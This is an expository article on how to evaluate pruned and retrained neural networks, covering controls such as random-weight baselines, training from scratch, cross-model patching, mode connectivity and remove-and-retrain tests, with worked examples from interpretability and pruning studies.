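The score of 86.9 for grammatical links is better evidence of what BERT's layers had learned than the 93.4 for parts of speech. With random layers, the search scored 32.6 points lower on grammatical links but still reached 87.5 on parts of speech, probably because most words can be labelled without looking at their context. The difference between the scores with trained and random layers is not an exact measure of what BERT had learned, because the search may use trained and random weights differently.

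Cao and colleagues also limited what the search could learn by making one decision for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices instead of one for each neuron. The search still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links. A mask with 72 decisions can store very little information, so most of that performance must come from BERT's weights and the trained output layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons throughout research on how networks work. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper notes that different random comparisons test different things. For example, resetting only the layers shows what the word vectors supply, while a partly trained network can show whether a result needs the full training. The control should also use the same model as the main experiment.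 In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for interpretable features found none of 175 in untrained versions of two language models, but 11 of 175 in an untrained version of a third.

Mask experiments can still be informative even though a search can find a working subnetwork in an untrained model, because researchers can also test what happens when the subnetwork is removed. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks on tasks that combined two rules, such as picking the one image in four where a shape was not both inside another and touching it. They then searched for a subnetwork that applied only one of the rules, and removed it to see whether the network lost that rule but kept the other. The search also found subnetworks that favoured one rule in untrained networks, but removing them did not have the selective effect expected of separate mechanisms.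 The effects of removal in trained networks differed statistically from those in untrained networks in all four language results, but in only three of the six image results.

An evaluator can also search for a behaviour that the trained network certainly doesn't have. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, then used learned masks to extract small circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, applied the method to a simple task, predicting "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person, and found that about 10 nodes were enough. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy.

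Even for the sensible task, the circuit worked differently from the model. In the full model, an attention head attended back to the name, but in the extracted circuit the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit relied on nodes that responded almost only to names. Pruning had produced a substitute mechanism without changing any of the remaining weights.

New examples can expose such substitutes. In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that rule. Many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences.

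Normalisation helps explain how such small circuits can score so well, because it enlarges the contributions that remain once most nodes are gone. When Drori held the scale factors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. Holding the factors fixed improved the circuits' answers on new sentences in the larger model but made them worse in the smaller one.

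### What an average score hides

Pruning can badly damage a small part of what a network does while leaving its average score nearly unchanged. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Zhang used Wanda, a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its usual input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. That drop alone would lower the average across all 1,000 classes by only 0.044 percentage points.

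Zhang had already identified a circuit for each of 100 classes in the intact model, so he could test where the damage had occurred. Restoring the weights removed from the alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total loss in the log-probability of the right class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. Since restoring a few percent of the network's weights was enough, much of the original mechanism had probably survived pruning, even in classes where accuracy had fallen sharply.

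In networks that Zhang pruned to 90% and then retrained, classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy, with moderate rank correlations of about 0.4. Zhang also cites earlier studies, including Hooker and colleagues (2019), in which pruning did the most harm to particular classes, groups of people and unusual examples.

An evaluator should therefore compare the intact and pruned networks on each class or type of example, and report the largest losses as well as the average. For a grammar test, that means scoring sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" separately. Small differences between classes may be due to chance, particularly with few test examples. Zhang had 50 test images per class, so the alligator result means that correct answers fell from 46 to 24.

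### Modular weights, unchanged computation

A pruned network might be easier to interpret because it has fewer connections to trace. Zhang found that pruning made DeiT-III's weights more modular, meaning that its neurons formed groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Modularity, measured by comparing the network's weights with shuffled copies, rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. Most of the increase at 70% came from the pattern of removed weights, since the measure was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept that pattern.

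Pruning did not make the computation more modular. Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the network's decisions about one class while every other node was held at its average output. This took an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned networks. The circuits for different classes also shared at least as large a proportion of their nodes as before pruning. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

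These pruned networks had been retrained, so Zhang also retrained the original network without pruning it. This control mattered for some measures, such as a score for how well the neurons most important to a class distinguished it from other classes. The score fell from 0.853 to 0.773 with retraining alone, and was 0.791 in the network that Zhang had pruned to 70% and retrained in the same way. Without the control, pruning would have seemed to make these neurons less specific.

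The difference from Gao and colleagues' models may be due to when the weights became sparse. Zhang suggests that a network trained with few connections can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes connections after the computation has formed. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two methods on the same vision transformer. Lepori and colleagues similarly found that pruning hardly changed how separately three of their image networks handled two rules.

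Pruning made DeiT-III more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their average outputs, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy. The versions with 70% of their weights removed kept 50% to 55%, and those with 90% removed kept 1% or 2%. An evaluator who ablates a component in a pruned network should therefore compare the damage with that from random ablations in the same network. A large drop in accuracy may only mean that the network can no longer tolerate much damage of any kind.

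## Telling retained from relearned ability after retraining

Retraining changes the weights that survived pruning, so the final score reflects both what those weights could already do and what the network has learned since. Suppose a network picks the right verb in 95% of sentences. Pruning lowers the score to 50%, the same as guessing, and ten passes through the training data raise it to 93%. The remaining weights may have held most of the old grammar mechanism and needed only a small repair, or the retraining may have taught the network grammar again.

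To estimate how much the data alone can teach, an evaluator can take a network of the same pruned shape, start it from random weights, and train it on the same data for the same time. The table shows three invented results for such a network next to the pruned one:

| Epochs of training | Pruned network | New network learns at once | New network catches up | New network stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
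| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 75% |

If the new network learns immediately, the pruned network's recovery is no evidence that it retained anything. If the new network catches up later, the old weights sped up learning, but the final score didn't depend on them. If it stays behind, the old weights supplied something the new network couldn't learn in ten epochs. This may not be grammar, because the pruned network may also have kept its knowledge of word meanings, which the new network has to learn too. A never-taught model, which lacks only the ability in question, is a fairer comparison when one is available.

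### The dispute over training from scratch

Engineers have argued about this comparison for years, because it also decides whether pruning a large network is worth the trouble. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested six methods of structured pruning and one of unstructured pruning on image classifiers. They trained new networks of the pruned shape in two ways. One version got as many epochs as the large original network. The other got roughly as much computation, which allows more epochs because each one costs a small network less, although on ImageNet they stopped at double the number. The table gives some typical accuracies. (Filters are the image-network counterpart of neurons.)

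| Network and images | Parts pruned | Pruned and retrained | New, equal epochs | New, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, small photographs | Filters | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Filters | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

After structured pruning, networks with the pruned architecture that were trained from scratch usually did at least as well as the retrained ones. After unstructured pruning, they mostly matched the retrained networks on small photographs but did worse on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues concluded that a structurally pruned network's performance depends more on its architecture than on the weights it inherits.

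The pruned network's shape can carry information from the original. One pruning method compares filters across all layers and removes the least important. In VGG-16, it kept all 64 filters of the second layer but only about 48 of the 512 in the eleventh. For some networks, shapes found this way needed only a fifth as many parameters as evenly thinned ones to reach the same accuracy when trained from scratch. More modern designs often showed no such advantage. A strict evaluator would therefore also train an evenly thinned network, whose shape does not depend on what the original learned.

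Another comparison is to reset the surviving weights to the random values they had before training. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin, those values make a pruned network easier to train. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed, the original values gave 0.68 percentage points higher accuracy than fresh random ones at a low learning rate. At a higher rate, which produced better networks, the difference was 0.02 points.

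The learning rate also affected the main result. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, objected that the pruned networks had been poorly retrained. They repeated the ResNet-34 experiment, retraining the pruned network for 20 epochs at a low, fixed learning rate. It reached 72.91% accuracy, against 73.62% for a new network. Extending the retraining to 90 epochs at the same rate barely helped (72.94%). With 90 epochs and a learning rate that fell in stages, the pruned network reached 73.88%, higher than the new one.

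Wang and colleagues then removed between 10% and 95% of the filters from two ResNets. With the better of two retraining schedules, the pruned network beat the new network in 11 of 12 comparisons. When they removed 70% of the filters or less, it did so by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The exception was a ResNet-18 with 90% of its filters removed, which scored 53.55% against the new network's 56.93%. They write that the exception was at 95%, but it is at 90% in their figures. They repeated that experiment with much the same result and had no explanation for it.

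One paper argues that pruning makes a network hard to train. In a network that trains well, a small change to the input changes the output by about the same amount. The more heavily a network was pruned, the less its output changed. Retraining restores this response, but slowly. In a simple seven-layer network for reading digits, pruned by 90%, ordinary retraining for 90 epochs reached at most 87.8% accuracy. Adjusting the inherited weights to restore the response before retraining raised this to 92.8% in the same number of epochs. So poor recovery doesn't show that a pruned network's weights hold nothing useful, because the network may just be hard to train. The adjustment helped in only one of three more realistic networks.

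For an evaluator, the two studies disagree less than they seem to, because neither supports treating a high score after long retraining as a sign of retained ability. If a new network matches the retrained one, as Liu and colleagues found, the final score is no evidence that the inherited weights were needed. The retrained network may still be using them, since two networks can reach 73% by different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues showed that inherited weights can help, but at moderate levels of pruning the new network came within a point of the retrained one, so training alone could produce nearly all of the final accuracy.

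Both sides also chose training budgets that suited an engineering comparison. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues trained new networks for 90 epochs or more and retrained pruned ones for 20, which is fair if the large network's original training counts toward the pruned network's total. To find out whether 20 epochs could have taught the ability, an evaluator has to train the new network for 20 epochs too.

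*Small LLMs* (2026) compares language models trained from pruned weights with models trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. Starting from pruned weights consistently gave better results, but the advantage shrank as the pruning became more severe. The advantage was clearest with fine-grained pruning, where the paper concludes that the inherited weights carried knowledge that extra training tokens alone could not recover.

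### The recovery curve

A pruned network's score before retraining is a poor guide to its score afterwards. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, removed 95.6% of the weights from an 18-layer ResNet that classified small photographs. Its error rate rose by 74 percentage points under magnitude pruning and by 21 under a method that estimates how much each weight affects the loss. After retraining, both versions had error rates within 0.2 points of the original network's.

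Across all their runs with this network, the rank correlation between the damage just after pruning and the final error was only 0.20. It was 0.27 for another photograph classifier and 0.67 for a small network that read digits. In both photograph classifiers, the difference in training loss between the two pruning methods disappeared within one epoch. An evaluator who first tests a network after an epoch of retraining may therefore be unable to tell whether it kept most of its working ability after pruning or lost nearly all of it.

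It therefore makes sense to test after 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps as well as at the end of each epoch, and to plot the new network's scores on the same axes. Separate curves for different types of example can also show whether the network learned a shortcut first, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun.

The surviving weights matter in some way. When Laurent and colleagues removed the same share of weights at random, the photograph classifiers never rose above chance, no matter how long the retraining lasted. But random removal may have left them untrainable, in which case their failure is weak evidence about stored knowledge.

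### Concepts that reappear elsewhere

A recovery curve shows when an ability returns, but not where in the network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to find out where in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. For each neuron, they compared the average activation on place names with that on other words, then pruned the half of the neurons with the largest differences.

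In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, pruning lowered the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. (F1 combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) Two epochs of retraining raised the score to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928. Before pruning, layer 6 had the largest share (22%) of the neurons that responded most to place names. Afterwards, it had 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share (20%).

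Some neurons seem to have taken on place names because they already responded to something similar. One neuron in layer 5 had responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Two epochs into retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight epochs they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but also "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again. If this is typical, a relearned ability is partly retained, because retraining builds on related knowledge that the pruning missed. Lo and colleagues call this a tendency because the relation between old and new responses varied widely.

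The evidence for relocation is incomplete. The researchers measured neurons' responses but did not intervene on the neurons, and a neuron that responds to place names may have no influence on the output. Part of the shift between layers could also come from the ranking. Because it orders neurons relative to one another, pruning the top half was bound to move others up.

The speed of the recovery is also hard to interpret. DistilBERT first learned the task in only three epochs, so two may be enough to relearn it. A useful control would be to prune the same neurons from a copy that had never learned the task, then train it for two epochs. Its score would show how much of the 0.915 could have come from retraining alone.

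DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, raises a further doubt, because Lo and colleagues also pruned the same number of its neurons at random:

| Neurons pruned from DistilGPT2 | F1 before | F1 after pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that responded most to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Random pruning did over four times as much damage, so in this model the task can't have depended most on the neurons that responded most to place names. Both versions ended above their starting score, so the retraining must have added some ability the original model lacked. To measure that gain, the evaluator needs to train the unpruned model for the same eight extra epochs.

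### Language models with missing layers

Removing whole layers from a large language model is a more practical test because it speeds up the model without special hardware. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them. Llama-3.1-8B kept 90% of its original score on classification tests, where the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. It kept 63% on tests where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary.

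These percentages exaggerate the difference, because guessing earns points only on the classification tests. PIQA, for example, offers two answers to each question about everyday physical tasks. The unpruned model scored about 80% and the retrained one 72.6%, or 91% retention. A model that guessed would score 50%, or 62% retention. The retrained model kept (72.6 − 50) / (80 − 50), or about 75%, of the original's lead over guessing. Retention also varied among the written tests, from 76% on the maths problems of GSM8K to 39% on one of the two programming tests.

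Shrestha and colleagues then retrained pruned models specifically for GSM8K. The unpruned version of each model generated eight answers to every problem in the training set, and they trained the pruned version on about 54,000 of these answers.

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
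| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Llama's 51.5% doesn't measure how much of its mathematical ability survived, because the retraining also taught it mathematics. Each training answer is a worked solution from a model that still has the ability. In another experiment, they retrained the pruned Llama on a general collection of about 90,000 prompts. It reached 37.2% on GSM8K with the collection's own answers and 60.1% with answers by the unpruned model. The extra 23 points may reflect better teaching, or answers in a style that suits what the pruned model still knows. The scores can't separate these two explanations.

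The 60.1% score also shows that 51.5% is not the upper limit, even though the lower score came from training on the tested task itself. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible, and a different training method might well recover more.

Training from scratch is of little use as a control here. A network with random weights would almost certainly score close to zero after training on 54,000 worked solutions, because it would also have to learn English from them. Its failure would show that the pruned model had retained a great deal, but not that any of it was arithmetic.

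To test arithmetic more directly, the researchers asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Each answer was a single digit, and therefore a single token, so guessing among the ten digits would score about 10%. Pruned models averaged 29%. Retraining helped, but they stayed well below their unpruned versions. Llama reached about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. Minitron, a version of Llama with half its layers removed, scored 13% even after further training on about 94 billion tokens, compared with 58% for the original.

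A failure on a one-token answer can't be due to rambling or lost formatting, so this is good evidence of damage to the computation itself. Shrestha and colleagues also treat it as a minimum level of damage because they consider the questions simpler than word problems, but that doesn't seem right. The unpruned Llama scored 79.3% on the word problems and only 60% on these questions, and Minitron also did better on the word problems (23.9%). A model that writes out its working can do one step at a time, whereas here it has to finish two operations before it produces its first token, which is harder with fewer layers. The one-token test may overstate how much arithmetic the model has lost when it can write out the steps, although some written solutions did contain plain errors, such as 32 × 6 = 364.

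### Testing whether the old mechanism is still at work

Comparing scores can show how much inherited weights help, but an evaluator has to look inside the retrained network to learn which mechanism it uses. The simplest test is to repeat the ablations that identified the mechanism in the original network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) did this with a model trained further on the Mary and John task, without pruning. Ablating the original groups of heads changed the margin between the two names much more than it had before the further training, which suggests that the model had strengthened its old circuit.

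Ablating the heads can lower the margin more after retraining even if their share of it hasn't grown, because training on the task tends to raise the margin. If the margin rises from 3 to 9 and the drop from ablation rises from 1 to 3, the heads account for a third of the margin in both cases. The evaluator should therefore also report the drop as a share of the margin, and allow for backup components that may compensate for the ablated heads.

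Exchanging activations between the two networks tests whether they encode information in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the method, which it calls cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching moves an activation between two inputs in one model, whereas here, as *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out, both models get the same input. To apply it to a pruned network, the evaluator would:

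1. Run the original network on a sentence and record the output of one head.
2. Run the retrained network on the same sentence, ablate that head, and record how far the margin falls.
3. Put the original network's output in the head's place, and see how much of the margin returns.

Suppose the retrained network has a margin of 2.6, which falls to 0.5 when the head is removed and returns to 2.5 when the head's output from the original network is substituted. The retrained network then still depends on that head, and its later layers can still use the old signal. If the margin stays at 0.5 after the substitution, the later layers probably need the information in a different form. Without the removal step, a head that no longer matters would pass the test, because any replacement would leave the margin at 2.6. A new network of the same shape is a useful control. Its heads developed independently,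 so their outputs should not work as replacements even if it does the task equally well.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* studied how models track the things a text mentions. After further training, the original circuit was still there and did the same job, with some additional components. The paper covers one task and three retrained models, and it calls for more cases before treating this result as typical. None of the three models had lost part of its circuit to pruning, which would make retraining more likely to build a new mechanism.

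### A path between two sets of weights

The weights themselves offer a third test. An evaluator can move in a straight line from one network's weights, θ₁, to the other's, θ₂, and measure the loss along the way:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ₁ + t × θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.3. If the loss midway between their weights is about 0.25 or lower, there is no barrier at that point. A loss of 1.4 would indicate a barrier. The two networks must have the same shape, so the evaluator fills in a pruned network's missing weights with zeros.

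In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjecture that a barrier means the networks use different mechanisms, in the sense that they respond to different features of the input, such as an object's shape or its background. This is a looser sense than a difference in internal computation. The researchers trained image classifiers on photographs with an added small box whose position revealed the right answer, then continued training on photographs without boxes.

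With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the classifier before and after this second stage, and it kept using the box. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier, and the classifier now ignored the box. A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every photograph in the first stage had a box. In that case, the classifier had learned nothing about the photographs themselves and had to develop a new mechanism.

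In one experiment by Lubana and colleagues, retraining left a classifier's shortcut of relying on boxes almost intact, but an ordinary test score would not have revealed this. After retraining at a small learning rate on 2,500 photographs without boxes, the classifier scored 75.8% on other photographs without them, which suggests that retraining had worked. But when the researchers kept the box and swapped the photograph for an unrelated one, the classifier still gave the answer the box indicated 90.1% of the time.

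A clear path is weaker evidence than a barrier. Lubana and colleagues note that networks with different mechanisms can sometimes have a clear straight path between them, particularly if the mechanisms are about equally complex. Curved paths don't distinguish mechanisms, since the researchers easily found clear ones between classifiers that used the box and classifiers that didn't. A barrier can also mislead, because shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the position of a network's weights but not its outputs. The evaluator therefore has to match up the neurons before drawing the line, especially for networks that started from different random weights.

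The results also suggest that retraining a pruned network with a small learning rate, as is usual, favours whatever mechanism is left. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that a large learning rate destroyed most of the inherited knowledge in one of their networks. An evaluator should therefore report both the learning rate and the number of epochs.

### Same behaviour, smaller circuit

Researchers can also use training to change a circuit deliberately while keeping the behaviour the same. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections between components. Each round cuts the least important 30% of the remaining connections. Cutting a connection means replacing its value with the one it has on a matching prompt with a different right answer. The method then trains a small set of added weights until the model's output through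 the remaining connections resembles the original model's output. If accuracy falls by more than five points or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this procedure to four behaviours in eight models. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best existing search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of eight on average. When he ran the same procedure without training any weights, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 cases. Training therefore caused most of the reduction, so finding a small circuit in a retrained model does not show that the original model had one.

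The condensed circuit could still be a substitute that formed during training. To make this less likely, the method trains the model to match the original's whole output distribution, because training only on correct answers could reteach the task through the remaining connections. But matching the original's outputs can also teach the task, as can training on answers written by the unpruned Llama, and it doesn't determine how the model produces those outputs.

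Comparing connections before and after the training gives better evidence. Senthil Kumar ranked the original model's connections and took as many from the top as the model needed to do the task about as well. In the median case, this set contained every connection in the condensed circuit, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in the published circuit. It kept all three name movers and dropped three of the eight backups. So most of the condensed circuit was already important before the training, and the behaviour seems to have become concentrated there instead of moving elsewhere.

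In another control, training the model through a random set of connections of the same size did not match the condensed circuit in any of the 32 cases. This is limited evidence that training can't build the behaviour just anywhere, because the smallest circuits have 16 connections or fewer, and a random set that small will rarely link the input to the output at all.

The same connections can also perform a different computation after retraining, because the weights have changed. Senthil Kumar tested for this on the Mary and John task by changing the signal that, in the published account, determines which name the name movers avoid. If the account is right, the model should switch to the other name. The condensed circuit switched in 93.0% of cases, but the unmodified model did so in only 64.5%. The condensed circuit follows the published description more closely than the original model does,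 perhaps because the training removed parallel routes and backups that the description leaves out.

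## Separating the removed part from other changes in the architecture

To find out what a block contributes, engineers often compare a network that has it with one that doesn't. A block is a group of layers that a design repeats, such as an attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it. The smaller network may score lower because it lacks the block's intended function, but removing a block changes several other things too, and any of them could be the cause:

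| What else changes | Possible effect on the score | Comparison that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The smaller network has less room to store what it learns | Widen the remaining layers until the counts match |
| Depth | A computation that takes several steps in a row may no longer fit | Substitute a block of equal depth without the feature in question |
| Normalisation | The block's normalisation layers disappear with it | Change the type of normalisation in both networks |
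| Signal scale | Later layers receive a weaker or stronger signal than in training | Rescale the signal to its usual size |
| Ease of training | The new network may learn badly with the old settings | Tune the learning rate and training time for each network |

These comparisons also introduce changes, since a widened layer isn't quite the same as the original layer. An evaluator usually needs more than one comparison.

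### A path around the convolutions

Normalisation accounted for most of the difference in a case from Tian's *Beyond receptive fields* (2026). The case uses convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence, for example by which of two populations each part of a chromosome comes from. These networks compute each position's output from a few positions around it. Stacking blocks widens this window, called the receptive field, which engineers usually treat as the limit of what the network can take into account. In Tian's main design, one block reaches 9 positions and nine blocks reach 2,049 of the 4,096 in a sequence, so the last eight blocks appear to supply all the long-range context.

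Each block also contains two normalisation layers. A normalisation layer subtracts the average of a set of activations from each activation, then divides the result by the set's spread. If the set covers the whole sequence, every position's output depends on every other position, even if the convolutions only reach nearby positions.

Suppose the layer subtracts a single average taken over all positions and both of its channels, each of which holds one number per position. Channel 1 averages +0.8 in a sequence mostly from population A and −0.8 in one mostly from population B. Channel 2 is always 0, so the joint average is +0.4 for the first sequence and −0.4 for the second. After the subtraction, channel 2 holds −0.4 at every position of the first sequence and +0.4 at every position of the second. The rest of the network can now determine the majority population from channel 2, which previously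 carried no information.

Tian derives the general result by differentiating the layer. Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the n activations in the set, and γ and β two learned constants. The layer turns activation x into z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β. A small change in activation s then affects output t by:

∂z_t/∂x_s = (γ/σ) × [δ − (1 + x̂_t × x̂_s)/n]

Here x̂ is (x − μ)/σ, and δ is 1 if s and t are the same activation and 0 otherwise. Together, these derivatives form the layer's Jacobian. With 8 channels and 4,096 positions, n is 32,768, so changing any other activation typically affects an output about 0.00003 times as much as changing the output's own activation. But adding the same amount to every activation leaves all the outputs unchanged, because the average rises by that amount too. The combined effect of all the other activations must therefore be equal and opposite to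 the effect of the output's own activation. An evaluator who alters one position at a time will miss this combined effect, even though it is as strong as the direct one.

How much this path helps depends on the task. In one artificial task, each position gave only weak evidence of its label, and labels changed so rarely that most sequences had only one. An ideal predictor would be right about 55% of the time using 9 positions and 97.6% of the time using all 4,096. Tian's network with a reach of 9 positions scored 96.7%. An ideal predictor given only the share of each label in the sequence, which is roughly the information the normalisation average carries, could also have reached 97.6%.

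### Ablating the blocks and training without them

Tian ablated the eight long-range blocks in a trained network and also trained a network that never had them. The table gives the accuracy lost on simulated chromosomes, in percentage points, for five kinds of normalisation.

| What the normalisation averages over | Lost by ablation | Lost by training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
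| No normalisation | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Stored averages from training (BatchNorm) | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| The sequence, one channel at a time (InstanceNorm) | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| The sequence, in groups of channels (GroupNorm) | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

With GroupNorm, ablating the blocks lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 55.1%, close to guessing, but a network trained without them reached 91.6%. Over five levels of difficulty, ablation overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold compared with retraining. On real human chromosomes, the overstatement was 16.1-fold (29.2 points with ablation against 1.8 with retraining). This second ratio is imprecise because the 1.8 varied a lot between training runs, and changing it by one standard deviation would make the ratio about 10 or 38.

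Tian argues that ablation cuts part of the normalisation path along with the blocks, and the remaining weights can't get the information any other way. A network trained without the blocks learns to get it from the normalisation layers it still has. Parameter count can't explain the pattern, since the eight blocks add the same 200,000 or so parameters in every row but account for 37 points in some rows and about 4 in others.

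The table is better evidence of what a new network can learn than of what ablation broke. Ablation caused a drop of 41 to 47 points in every row, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from retraining. A more direct test would leave the convolutions in place and hold only the sequence averages constant in those eight blocks. Another useful test would be to train a network of nine blocks whose windows don't widen from block to block. It would have the same depth, parameter count and normalisation, but would reach only 41 positions.

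Ablation also gave the misleading impression that harder tasks need much more long-range context than easier ones. When Tian removed only the six longest-range blocks, the network kept 79% of its lead over guessing on the easiest task but 28% on the hardest. With retraining, it kept 97% on the easiest and 90% on the hardest.

The effect disappears if the normalisation doesn't average over the current sequence. After training, BatchNorm uses stored averages instead. The per-token normalisation in transformers averages only within each token's vector, so it passes no information between tokens. Transformers would also gain little if it did, because attention already spans the sequence. When Tian gave a transformer normalisation along the whole sequence, its accuracy changed by at most 0.25 points.

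Frequent label changes weaken the effect too, because the majority label then reveals less about any one position. The long-range blocks contributed 8.3 times as much without the normalisation path as with it when sequences averaged 0.29 label changes, but only 1.3 times as much when they averaged about ten.

Tian read the code of 13 published sequence labellers and found the path in two of them. One paper described a normalisation layer that its code created but never applied, so checking the code is safer than relying on the paper's description. If the code contains the path, Tian recommends repeating the comparison with normalisation applied at each position separately. If the conclusion changes, the first result was partly due to the normalisation.

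### Two different questions

Ablation tests whether a particular trained network depends on a part. Training without the part tests whether a network needs it to learn the task. The answers can differ in either direction:

| After ablation | After training without the part | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score falls | The trained network depends on the part, and the new one found no adequate substitute |
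| Score falls | Score holds | The trained network depends on the part, but a network can learn the task without it |
| Score holds | Score falls | The part helps a network learn the task but isn't needed to perform it |
| Score holds | Score holds | The part is unnecessary, or other parts can do its job |

As with pruned networks trained from scratch, a good score from the new network doesn't show whether it uses the old mechanism. Tian's network, retrained without the long-range blocks, performed nearly as well as the original, so the blocks are hardly worth including for that task. But it would be wrong to conclude that they did nothing in the original network.

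The same two questions arise when researchers remove parts of the input. Some methods rank the pixels of an image by how much they matter to a classifier, and researchers often check these rankings by blanking out the top pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered photographs scored 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images looked unfamiliar to the classifier, since the remaining 10% of pixels held enough information to train a fairly good one.

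The remove-and-retrain test blanks out the pixels ranked most important in both the training and test images, then trains new classifiers from random weights, five for each condition. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when pixels are removed at random. Several popular ranking methods did no better than random removal.

An artificial example shows why the retraining matters. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked them in the worst order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

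The test can still miss pixels that mattered to the original classifier. If two patches of an image carry the same information and the original classifier used only one, a new classifier trained without that patch can learn from the other, and accuracy won't fall until both are removed. The researchers acknowledge this, and that the retrained network isn't the one whose pixels they ranked. Random removal doesn't correct every bias either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test persistently favours blurry importance maps.

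### Temporary and permanent lesions

Neuroscientists sometimes get conflicting results from silencing a brain area for an hour and destroying it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. When the researchers silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats performed far worse. Yet rats with larger, permanent lesions in the same area still had the skill when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat underwent both procedures, with the same two results.

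Zebra finches showed a similar contrast. Silencing a small area called Nif made adult birds' songs resemble the babbling of young ones. After the researchers destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds sang close to normally when they resumed singing two days later. Relearning can't explain the recovery, because neither the rats nor these birds had practised in between.

The researchers then recorded activity in HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and controls the timing of the song. Immediately after a lesion to Nif, activity in HVC fell, its pattern during song changed, and some songs broke down. The activity and the songs recovered over the next few days. In a simulation, this recovery could happen if HVC neurons adjusted their own sensitivity until they were about as active as before, though the researchers don't rule out other mechanisms.

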